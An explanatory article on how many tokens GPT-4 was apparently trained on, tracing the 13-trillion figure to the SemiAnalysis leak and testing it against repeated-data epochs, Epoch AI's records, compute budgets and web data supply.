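# How many tokens was GPT-4 trained on? The 13-trillion estimate and its repeated data

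## What was claimed about GPT-4's training data, and by whom?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but has never published how much text it used to train the model. The usual estimate, about 13 trillion tokens, comes from an article that the research firm SemiAnalysis sold to its subscribers in July 2023. Many people who repeat the figure got it second or third hand, and some of its original meaning has been lost in the retelling.

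### Tokens, epochs and experts

A language model reads text in tokens, each of which is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word, or four characters. Lockwood, who keeps a table of training datasets, lists GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, at 300 billion tokens and 1.2 terabytes, which is four bytes per token. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions.

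Developers often train a model on the same data more than once. Each full pass over a set of data is called an epoch (not to be confused with the research institute Epoch AI). When data is repeated, developers can count either every token processed in training, including repeats, or only the unique tokens in the dataset. Suppose a dataset holds 100 tokens of prose and 10 tokens of code, and the developer trains on the prose twice and the code four times. The model has then processed 240 tokens, although the dataset contains only 110 unique tokens. It is accurate to say that the model was "trained on 240 tokens", but a reader who takes that as the size of the dataset will overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

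Model size is similarly ambiguous. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter, or adjustable number, to process every token. A mixture of experts replaces part of the network with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Its total parameter count is therefore much larger than its count of active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token.

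### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the origin of the training data in one sentence, as a mix of publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from third-party providers. OpenAI said it was withholding details of the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method because of the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of models like GPT-4.

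The same document gives a few more details about the data, but none that indicate its size. The vast majority of the pre-training data ends in September 2021, with a small amount of later material. OpenAI deliberately mixed in part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and found that it had also included portions of the benchmark BIG-bench by accident.

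Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was franker about the reasons for the secrecy two days after the launch. He told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, in an interview reproduced by Thompson (2023), who maintains a long-running page of GPT-4 news and rumours. The report does give benchmark scores and admit limitations, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the model line, credits OpenAI with setting a precedent for openness about a model's strengths and weaknesses. That openness did not extend to what went into the model. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a transparency scorecard for GPT-4, still listed "Not disclosed" in its data section. It gave no credit for data licences either, because OpenAI's sentence about public and licensed data contains no breakdown.

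### The SemiAnalysis article

On 10 July 2023, SemiAnalysis, which covers the semiconductor and AI industries, published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023), SemiAnalysis's chief analyst and a guest author, tried to supply nearly all the details that OpenAI had left out. They began with a different explanation of the secrecy, saying that OpenAI was hiding the architecture because competitors could replicate it.

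In the free part of the article, Patel and Wong said only that they had gathered "a lot of information on GPT-4 from many sources". They did not name these sources or indicate whether they were OpenAI staff, suppliers, documents or other people repeating what they had heard. They promised a token count and the composition of the dataset, but the free text ends at the heading "Model Architecture". Readers had to pay to check the dataset claims, and the paid part gave no source for them.

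The paid text is nonetheless easy to find. A GitHub user, ykk648 (2023), posted a copy of the whole article under its original title on 11 July. The copy looks genuine because its opening matches the free part on SemiAnalysis's site, and many sentences from the paid part appear word for word in a summary that someone else published the same day.

In the section on the dataset, Patel and Wong write that GPT-4 was trained on roughly 13 trillion tokens, but add, "This dataset is not 13 trillion unique tokens." They write that OpenAI lacked high-quality tokens and therefore repeated what it had, training for 2 epochs on text and 4 on code. The 13 trillion figure counts these tokens each time they were repeated. It covers only the text training, since Patel and Wong describe a later stage for image input that used about 2 trillion more. They also write that 13 trillion tokens were too few for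 a model of this size.

For the model itself they give a total of about 1.8 trillion parameters, in 16 experts of about 111 billion each plus about 55 billion shared parameters. Each token passes through 2 experts. These numbers fit together:

- total parameters: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.83 trillion
- active parameters: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 277 billion, which Patel and Wong round to 280 billion

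This kind of internal consistency rules out little more than careless invention, because someone who had guessed the component figures could also have added them up.

The two writers are more confident about some claims than others. They "believe" the total is 1.8 trillion parameters, call the routing method "allegedly" simple, and "hear" about one of the ways OpenAI divided the work among its chips. They had heard from "reliable folks" about a trick for speeding up the model's answers but weren't sure whether to believe it, and they admit they could not find out much about the data from human feedback. They give the 13 trillion tokens and the epoch counts with no hedge beyond "roughly". They may have had a better source for those figures or may just have written that paragraph more confidently, and a reader can't tell which.

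Semafor, a news site, interviewed Patel about the article. He explained what tokens and experts are, repeated the count of 16 experts and mentioned that OpenAI had faced a shortage of data. He spoke of having "dissected" GPT-4 but, as in the article, named no source.

### How the claim spread

Within a day, Yam Peleg, a machine-learning developer, made the paid details public in a long summary that began by announcing that GPT-4's details had leaked. *GPT-4 details are leaked*, an issue of the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, reports that Peleg posted the summary on LinkedIn and took it down a few hours later because of copyright claims. Thompson archived the text as a deleted Twitter thread, so Peleg probably posted it in both places. A copyright claim protects the wording of a paid article whether or not the article is correct, so the deletion doesn't show that the leak was real.

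Peleg's thread includes the 13 trillion tokens, the important qualification that they are "not unique tokens", and the 2 and 4 epochs. He also sounded slightly more certain than Patel and Wong, writing "Confirmed" above the part on the mixture of experts, where they had not used the word.

Peleg's thread is a copy of Patel and Wong's article and can't count as a second source. It repeats a thousandfold error that independent sources are unlikely to have made. Patel and Wong wrote that GPT-4 needs about 560 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) to produce one token. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so 280 billion active parameters require about 560 billion operations, not 560 trillion. A reader pointed out the mistake in the comments under the article. The same wrong unit also appears in a Reddit summary that the AI researcher Raschka quoted in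 *New Foundation Models* in August 2023.

Some summaries soon dropped the qualification about repeated data. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), a news summary of 11 July, says GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, "including both text-based and code-based data", but doesn't mention epochs. The Reddit summary in Raschka's newsletter also gives the 13 trillion figure without the qualification. Thompson kept a note about repeated tokens, though his one-line version gives 15 experts of 120 billion parameters instead of 16 of 111 billion.

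The Decoder also named a dataset, RefinedWeb, that GPT-4 cannot have been trained on. Its summary said the training data "included CommonCrawl & RefinedWeb, totaling 13T tokens". CommonCrawl is a public archive of web pages that OpenAI had already used for GPT-3. RefinedWeb is a filtered extract from that archive, made by the team behind the Falcon language model. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* presented it in June 2023, after GPT-4 had launched in March. Thompson quotes OpenAI's statement that it spent eight months on safety work and iteration before the launch, which puts the end of training at about August 2022. The same page includes a Microsoft executive's recollection that OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, which is consistent with that date. The Falcon team also released only 600 billion of RefinedWeb's five trillion tokens, so OpenAI could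 not have downloaded the full set even in June 2023.

The mistake came from a summary of the paid paragraph. Patel and Wong wrote that 13 trillion "makes sense", given that the CommonCrawl text behind RefinedWeb amounts to about 5 trillion high-quality tokens. They were using RefinedWeb to gauge how much good text the web can yield. Their next sentence gives the token counts of two other models, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, which are clearly comparisons and not parts of GPT-4's training data. Peleg shortened the remark to "CommonCrawl & RefinedWeb are both 5T" and put it under the heading "Dataset Mixture". The Decoder then took it to mean that GPT-4 was trained on both datasets, although two sets of 5 trillion tokens add up to 10 trillion, not 13 trillion.

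Peleg built an argument on his compressed version. He reasoned that subtracting the known web data and the repeats left some tokens "unaccounted for", and that these must be OpenAI's secret data. He passed on rumours about Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, and speculation about LibGen, a pirate library of more than 4 million books; Sci-Hub, a pirate library of more than 80 million research papers; and all of GitHub, the largest public store of computer code. He himself thought that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand for as many courses as possible, and that this was why GPT-4 seemed clever to specialists in every field.

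Peleg labelled these claims as speculation and opinion, and none of them appears in Patel and Wong's section on the dataset, though their article mentions YouTube in the part about image training. The subtraction fails in any case, because the 5 trillion tokens were never a stated part of the mixture. GPT-4 may still have been trained on pirated books or textbooks, and Peleg did mention one kind of real evidence, papers in which researchers extracted memorised passages of books from the model. The leaked numbers aren't evidence either way. The Decoder called the textbook claim "speculation", but the Reddit summary that Raschka quoted gave "internet data, books, and research papers" as the source of the 13 trillion tokens, as if that were part of the leak.

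### Which parts had more than one teller

Rumours about GPT-4's size predate the SemiAnalysis article. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (24 March 2023) states flatly that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters, without attributing the figure to anyone. The reporter spoke to eight people for the story of Musk's break with OpenAI. Thompson's page joins the mention of those eight people to the parameter figure with an ellipsis, which makes the figure look well sourced, but the two are many paragraphs apart in the article.

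In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz gave a more specific version on the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. He described GPT-4 as an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same", and added that people pass this kind of information around but no one wants to say it aloud.

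Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts and nearly agree on its total size, but Hotz describes 8 experts of 220 billion parameters and SemiAnalysis 16 of 111 billion. They may even be describing the same design, since two experts process each token in SemiAnalysis's version, and together these have 222 billion parameters. This agreement gives the parameter figures some support, but less than three or four independent sources would, because Chintala's remark suggests that everyone could have been repeating the same industry gossip. SemiAnalysis may have been one source of that gossip. In January, before the launch, Patel (2023) promised subscribers in *The AI Brick Wall* to reveal which techniques GPT-4 would use.

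The token count has even less support. Hotz gave none, and said on the podcast that he knew less about how GPT-4 was trained than about its weights. Semafor's March article has no token figure. The other numbers that circulated in the spring of 2023 were calculations by outsiders. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) arrives at about 28 trillion by applying published scaling laws to a guessed model size, and Thompson's page lists a launch-day hypothesis of 10 trillion and his own estimates of 16 to 20 trillion. Every retelling of the 13 trillion figure, or of the 2 and 4 epochs, that has a traceable origin goes back to Patel and Wong.

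## How much distinct text does 13 trillion tokens imply, and what do other estimates say?

If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 6 trillion unique tokens, less than half of the 13 trillion that people usually quote. A more exact figure would require knowing how much of the training data was code, which neither OpenAI nor SemiAnalysis reported.

### From tokens seen to unique tokens

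Let s stand for the share of code among the 13 trillion tokens seen. GPT-4 then processed 13(1 − s) trillion tokens of text and 13s trillion tokens of code. Since it went through the text twice and the code four times, the unique tokens come to:

unique tokens = 13(1 − s)/2 + 13s/4 = 6.5 − 3.25s trillion

If code made up 20% of the tokens seen, the 10.4 trillion tokens of text would come from 5.2 trillion unique ones, and the 2.6 trillion tokens of code from 0.65 trillion, for a total of 5.85 trillion unique tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, the unique text alone would be 3.9 trillion words, or 39 million books of 100,000 words each.

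The 20% share for code is only an illustration, but the total number of unique tokens doesn't depend much on it. The total is 6.5 trillion with no code and 5.2 trillion with 40% code. It does matter whether a stated share refers to tokens seen or unique tokens, because code is repeated twice as often as text. In the example, code is 20% of the tokens seen but only 11% of the unique tokens.

The epoch counts are a larger source of error. Patel and Wong gave whole numbers, but a developer who samples good sources more often than poor ones would get a fractional average. If they rounded a figure between 1.5 and 2.5 to get 2 epochs for text, the same example gives between 4.8 and 7.6 trillion unique tokens.

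The count of "unique" tokens can also include duplicates. If forty websites carry the same news story and OpenAI failed to remove the copies, the story counts forty times. The amount of distinct text was therefore probably somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

### Epoch AI's 4.9 trillion

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 in its table of models with a training dataset of 4.9 trillion "datapoints". This is probably the 13-trillion-token estimate in different units rather than a separate estimate.

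Two of Epoch AI's choices about counting explain the difference. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for contributors, asked for distinct datapoints, "not multiplied by the number of epochs", and defined a datapoint for language models as a word. A companion document, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, prefers words because developers split text into tokens in different ways, so tokens from different models are not quite the same unit. It converts English text at 0.75 words per token, but calls its conversion rates "mainly guesstimates" and aims only at the right order of magnitude.

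Applying those rules to the SemiAnalysis figures gives 13 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 2 = 4.875 trillion words, which rounds to 4.9 trillion. This calculation is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's general rules, but the match is close enough to be persuasive. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), a paper that projects the supply of text and the growth of datasets, uses a slightly different rate of about 0.8 words per token, which would have given 5.2 trillion instead.

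The formula above would also give exactly 4.875 trillion, in unique tokens rather than words, if half of the tokens seen were code. But Patel and Wong wrote nothing to suggest so much code, and Epoch AI's guide prescribes words, so a conversion to words is the better explanation. Both calculations start from the 13 trillion figure.

The reconstructed sum treats all the data as text repeated twice and ignores the 4 epochs of code. If 20% of the tokens were code, correcting for this would lower the result from 4.9 to 4.4 trillion words. That is a small change for a record that Epoch AI labels "Speculative" in its current documentation, *Estimation*, which describes the GPT-4 compute figure as based on secondhand reporting. Epoch AI's entry shows what the SemiAnalysis claim implies, but it can't confirm the claim.

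Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which republishes Epoch AI's numbers, correctly explains that repeats don't count, but it gives the unit for language models as tokens in one passage and words in another. Someone who reads the 4.9 trillion figure as tokens rather than words will underestimate the dataset by a quarter.

### What mixed units do to comparisons

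Epoch AI's table uses both words and tokens as units. It lists GPT-3 at about 370 billion datapoints, close to the word count in *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, where Epoch AI multiplied the dataset's 499 billion tokens by 0.75 to get 374 billion words. The table lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, at 15 trillion, which is a token count. *What Happens During Model Pre-Training*, an explainer from AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, puts DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens at roughly 11 trillion words.

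The unit sometimes changes within one family of models. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI's table lists 1.5 trillion for the smaller model, which is 0.75 times the 2.0 trillion it lists for the larger. The table also lists 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations for training the smaller model. Training a dense model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so this works out to 2.0 trillion tokens.

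The GPT-3 and GPT-4 figures can be compared directly because Epoch AI entered both in words, and they show that the dataset grew about 13-fold. The table's figures for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are in different units, so DeepSeek's dataset appears three times as large as GPT-4's, when it is a little over twice as large in words.

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, going from 4.9 to 13 trillion takes about nine months. Roughly six of those months come from counting the repeats, and nearly three from counting tokens instead of words. Plotting GPT-4 at 13 trillion on Epoch AI's chart therefore makes it look about nine months further ahead than plotting it at 4.9 trillion.

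The choice matters even more for OpenAI's own rate of growth, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only about 300 billion tokens drawn from its 499-billion-token dataset. Tokens seen therefore grew 43-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or by a factor of 3.8 a year over the 2.8 years between the two releases, which is almost exactly the general trend. Unique data grew 13-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is well below the trend. Both growth rates depend on the same SemiAnalysis article.

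### Estimates that start from somewhere else

Thompson estimates GPT-4's dataset at 16 trillion tokens in 40 terabytes, adding "Maybe repeated tokens". The 40-terabyte figure comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who remarked in October 2022 that no human had been able to consume that much text. Brockman spoke nine months before the SemiAnalysis article, so his remark is independent of it. In the line Thompson quotes, though, Brockman doesn't name a model or say whether he means the text before or after filtering.

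To convert terabytes into tokens, Thompson built a table of likely data sources, which he calls a "best guess". For web pages, books and code, he used sizes from MassiveText, a dataset that DeepMind had described, and for a row called "Special" he used Google's Infiniset. Together with a few small items, these rows total 13.4 terabytes and 2.9 trillion tokens. The only other row, for transcripts of YouTube videos, adds 26.6 terabytes and 17 trillion tokens.

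The YouTube row accounts for 85% of the table's total of 20 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. Its 26.6 terabytes are exactly what is left of Brockman's 40 terabytes after subtracting the other rows, so Thompson seems to have used it to fill the gap. At the speaking rate in Epoch AI's older guide, about 13,700 English words an hour, 17 trillion tokens would need more than 900 million hours of speech. Thompson quotes a June 2023 press report that OpenAI had secretly trained some of its models on YouTube data, but the quoted passage doesn't include an amount.

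The row also lists too many tokens for its size in bytes, at only 1.6 bytes per token instead of the usual four. At four bytes per token, Brockman's 40 terabytes would hold about 10 trillion tokens, and the conversion in Epoch AI's older guide (200 million English words per gigabyte) gives just under 11 trillion. Brockman's remark is therefore better evidence for 10 or 11 trillion tokens than for Thompson's 16 or 20 trillion.

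Brockman's 40 terabytes falls between the two sizes that SemiAnalysis's figures imply. At the same four bytes per token, 5.85 trillion unique tokens would fill about 23 terabytes, and all 13 trillion tokens seen would fill 52. He may have been speaking loosely, including some repeats, or describing raw text that OpenAI later filtered. If he meant GPT-4's data, the remark supports the general scale of the SemiAnalysis figures and would count against a dataset of 1 trillion or 50 trillion tokens, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 6 trillion from 10 trillion.

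Thompson (2026), a later account of how he estimates model sizes, says that he starts from a parameter count and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts the result using developers' statements, news, rumours and private conversations. He warns that a figure he shows as 2 trillion means about 1 to 3 trillion. With the same 50% margin, his 16 trillion for GPT-4 would mean about 8 to 24 trillion, which includes 13 trillion. This overlap is weak support because the range is so wide and because Thompson's GPT-4 page now includes the SemiAnalysis claim.

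Two cruder estimates also have an apparent method. One is the launch-day hypothesis of 10 trillion tokens on Thompson's page, which came from Kirill Gadjello. He paired it with about 500 billion parameters, which gives 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommended in 2022 for getting the most out of a training budget. Gadjello couldn't have copied SemiAnalysis, but if he used that ratio, his figure is the number of tokens OpenAI would have needed under DeepMind's rule and isn't evidence of how many it used.

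The other estimate comes from an anonymous Reddit user, quoted in the 2023 blog post *costs of agi*, who guessed 1.5 to 4 trillion tokens for a model of 600 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The user based the guess on doubt that OpenAI could finance a training run costing much more than $50 million. This argument doesn't depend on the SemiAnalysis article either, but its main premise is a guess about OpenAI's finances.

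### GPT-4 beside later models

When OpenAI released GPT-4, its 4.9 trillion datapoints were about two and a half times the next-largest entry in Epoch AI's table. Developers have since published larger figures, including those for Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in the table below. The figures for two models from April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, come from Thompson's list of tokens seen, which mixes published numbers with his own estimates.

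Developers usually report tokens seen, so the safest comparison is with GPT-4's 13 trillion. The last column instead compares the same figures with GPT-4's unique tokens, using the example of 5.85 trillion, on the assumption that the later developers repeated no data. Any repetition would make those ratios smaller.

| Model | Release | Tokens (trillions) | Multiple of GPT-4's tokens seen | Multiple of GPT-4's unique tokens, at most |
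|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 30.5 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

By the first measure, GPT-4 was close to the leading open models of 2024, although OpenAI had probably finished training it two years earlier. The amount of data developers could find without repeating it changed more, but it still grew more slowly than Epoch AI's trend would predict. At 3.7 times a year, datasets would have grown from 5.85 trillion unique tokens in March 2023 to about 94 trillion by April 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3 with 36 trillion.

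The ratios are also approximate because models can have different token vocabularies. AfterQuery explains that a model with a larger vocabulary can encode the same sentence in fewer tokens. If a later model has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, its dataset holds somewhat more text per token than GPT-4's.

Outside estimates for OpenAI's later models are no firmer than those for GPT-4. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI lists its dataset at 150 trillion datapoints, while Thompson gives 30 trillion tokens seen.

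## Does the figure fit GPT-4's computing budget and the data then available?

The 13 trillion tokens fit the chips and training time reported for GPT-4, and the web held enough text to supply them. But SemiAnalysis reported both the token count and the hardware figures, and at least one of the hardware figures looks as if it was calculated from the token count.

### From tokens to arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

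training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens seen

To predict a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. Epoch AI uses this rule in its database, counting only the active experts in a mixture of experts and multiplying by the number of epochs. A repeated token takes as much arithmetic as a new one, so we can use the rule to check whether GPT-4 saw 13 trillion tokens, but not whether OpenAI repeated any of them.

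With SemiAnalysis's figures for GPT-4, the rule gives:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

SemiAnalysis's own total is about 2.15 × 10²⁵, according to the copy of Peleg's thread that Thompson archived. The unrounded count of 277 billion active parameters gives an even closer result, 2.16 × 10²⁵.

### From chips to arithmetic

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. The thread says that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, for 90 to 100 days. It puts utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved, at 32% to 36%. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The middle of each range gives:

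25,000 × 312 trillion per second × 95 days × 34% ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is the same total as before. If the training time and utilisation could vary independently within their ranges, the hardware could have processed between 11.6 trillion tokens (90 days at 32%) and 14.4 trillion (100 days at 36%).

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the inputs come from one article and the utilisation may have been calculated rather than measured. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would do 6.07 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and 6.74 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. Dividing 2.18 × 10²⁵ by these gives 36% and 32%, exactly the ends of the reported range. Someone at OpenAI could have measured those values, but anyone who had the numbers of parameters, tokens, chips and days could have calculated them. If they were calculated, the hardware check gives 13 trillion tokens because the utilisation was derived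 from that figure. The range of 11.6 to 14.4 trillion would then be misleading too, because its upper end pairs the higher utilisation with the longer run, when it belongs with the shorter one.

The hardware figures still allow one test, of whether the implied utilisation is believable. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, so 32% to 36% is near the low end of the normal range. Peleg's thread calls it "extremely low" and attributes it partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy of the model. At 30% to 50%, the reported chips could have processed roughly 11 to 20 trillion tokens in 90 to 100 days. That would rule out 1 trillion or 50 trillion if the number of chips, the duration and the number of active parameters are right.

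The reported cost doesn't quite match the number of chips and the training time. The thread's figure of about $63 million, at roughly $1 per A100-hour, implies about 63 million chip-hours. But 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days add up to only 54 to 60 million. Rounding in the price or the number of chips could explain the gap.

### What happens if the active parameters are wrong

A model with more active parameters can process fewer tokens with the same compute, so the compute figure alone doesn't determine the number of tokens. The Decoder's report of George Hotz's rumoured design doesn't specify how many of the eight experts process each token. The table below divides 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's rounded estimate for GPT-4, by six times the active parameters to get the number of tokens.

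| Assumption about GPT-4 | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens seen (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert of 220 billion per token | 220 | 15.9 |
| SemiAnalysis's design | 280 | 12.5 |
| Two experts of 220 billion per token | 440 | 8.0 |
| Dense model of 1.8 trillion | 1,800 | 1.9 |

With two of Hotz's experts active, the same computing budget covers only about 8 trillion tokens. If OpenAI still trained on text twice and code four times, with code at 20% of the total, the unique tokens would fall from 5.85 trillion to 3.6 trillion.

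The 13 trillion figure depends on GPT-4 being a mixture of experts, as the last row shows. Training a dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 20 months on the reported chips at 34% utilisation.

### Epoch AI's compute estimate

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It says it calculated this from the training hardware and duration, so the 13 trillion tokens were not a direct input. Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from a model's parameters and data when it knows them, because estimates from hardware require a guess about utilisation.

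The estimate would be useful support for the token count if Epoch AI's secondhand hardware reports came from someone other than SemiAnalysis. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), a short analysis for Epoch AI, gives the training duration as 90 to 100 days. SemiAnalysis gives the same range, so Epoch AI probably took at least the duration from the leak.

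Epoch AI also labels its GPT-4 record "Speculative", which means it considers the record accurate only to within a factor of 30 in either direction. With 280 billion active parameters, that margin on the compute figure would allow anything from 0.4 trillion to 375 trillion tokens. The compute estimate may be more accurate than that, because the label describes the least certain of a record's compute, parameters and dataset size. Epoch AI calls the same estimate "Low-precision" on its separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

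### Statements from Nvidia, Inflection and OpenAI

Three companies or company leaders with better access than the public have commented on GPT-4's scale, but only Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned tokens. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reports that Huang said in his keynote at Nvidia's March 2024 conference that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and required "several trillion tokens" to train. On stage, Huang referred to OpenAI's latest model without calling it GPT-4. He might have known the real numbers because Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, but the 1.8 trillion figure had already been public for eight months.

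Huang's arithmetic suggests that he wasn't disclosing anything. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes his compute figure as "30 billion quadrillion floating point operations", or 3 × 10²⁵. If all 1.8 trillion parameters are active, that compute covers 2.8 trillion tokens, which fits "several trillion". If only 280 billion are active, it covers about 18 trillion, too many to fit that description. Huang was explaining why the industry needs bigger chips, and he seems to have used the rule for a dense model. His remark therefore doesn't support the 13-trillion figure and is poor evidence against it.

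In the same month, Inflection AI, a start-up that competed with OpenAI, launched a new model. The launch announcement, *Inflection-2.5* (2024), says that the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute and that the earlier Inflection-1 used about 4%. It doesn't explain how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute, and the company could have taken the number from the leak.

Epoch AI noticed that the 40% figure fits badly with its own estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Forty per cent of that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for its previous model, Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5, the newer and better model, had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2. If so, and if the 40% is exact, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 280 billion active parameters, that means at least about 15 trillion tokens. This is close to 13 trillion, but it depends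 on the assumption about Inflection-2.5 and on the leaked parameter count.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken only about cost. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that, when asked at an MIT event whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate. Fortune (2024) calls his answer vague.

A training cost is of little use for estimating tokens unless we know what it includes. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware outright would have cost an estimated $800 million. The paper puts the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, at $90 million before staff pay.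 Altman could have meant the final run at rental prices or the whole project.

Even if he meant only the final run, the token count would depend on the price of a chip-hour. At 34% utilisation and with 280 billion active parameters, $100 million pays for about 23 trillion tokens at $1 per A100-hour and about 11 trillion at $2. His answer is compatible with 13 trillion tokens, but also with much smaller and much larger numbers.

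### Was there enough text?

If SemiAnalysis's epoch counts are right, OpenAI would have needed about 6 trillion unique tokens. *Will we run out of data?* estimates that Common Crawl held about 130 trillion tokens in 2024 (95% confidence interval 100 to 260 trillion), so 6 trillion would be about 5% of it. The paper puts the whole indexed web, the part that search engines cover, at about 510 trillion.

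Much of that text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise of poor quality. The same paper estimates that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web data without making their models noticeably worse. This would leave 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens in Common Crawl, or somewhat fewer if the 130 trillion still contains duplicates.

GPT-4's data mostly ends in September 2021, when the archive was smaller. Under pessimistic assumptions, the archive held 100 trillion tokens in 2024 (the low estimate) and had grown by 10% a year (the top of the paper's range for the indexed web). That gives about 75 trillion tokens in 2021. Ten percent of that, 7.5 trillion, would have been enough even without OpenAI's licensed data.

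In the example with 20% code, GPT-4's unique text comes to 5.2 trillion tokens. RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens show that a developer could extract about that much from Common Crawl. So SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI ran short of high-quality text and repeated what it had is plausible, even though the web as a whole was far larger. But a dataset half the size would have been easier to collect, so we can't tell from the supply of text how much OpenAI used.

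YouTube transcripts would have added very little to GPT-4's training data. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours yield 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens. That is 0.1% of the 13 trillion training tokens and 0.2% of the unique tokens. OpenAI may still have valued the transcripts as examples of natural speech.

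Court cases could provide better evidence than these estimates, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records. Authors and publishers have sued the company over the use of their work in training, but no public filing or testimony from 2024 to 2026 is known to give the size of GPT-4's dataset. A plaintiff in a copyright case mainly needs to show that OpenAI copied particular works, and can do so without the total number of tokens becoming public.

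## Was it little or much data for a model of GPT-4's size?

Thirteen trillion tokens was probably about the right amount of data for GPT-4, given its reported compute. Yam Peleg, whose thread made the leak public, thought OpenAI should have used twice as many. His claim is based on a rule that DeepMind derived from dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule gives very different answers depending on which parameters you count.

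### The Chinchilla rule

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training data, because compute is proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best balance by training over 400 dense models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

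They estimated the optimum in three ways: by training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, by training models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and by fitting a formula to all the results. Each method suggested that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a model with twice the parameters needs twice the tokens. The advice from 2020 was to spend most of any extra compute on size. A developer who followed it with ten times the compute would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens.

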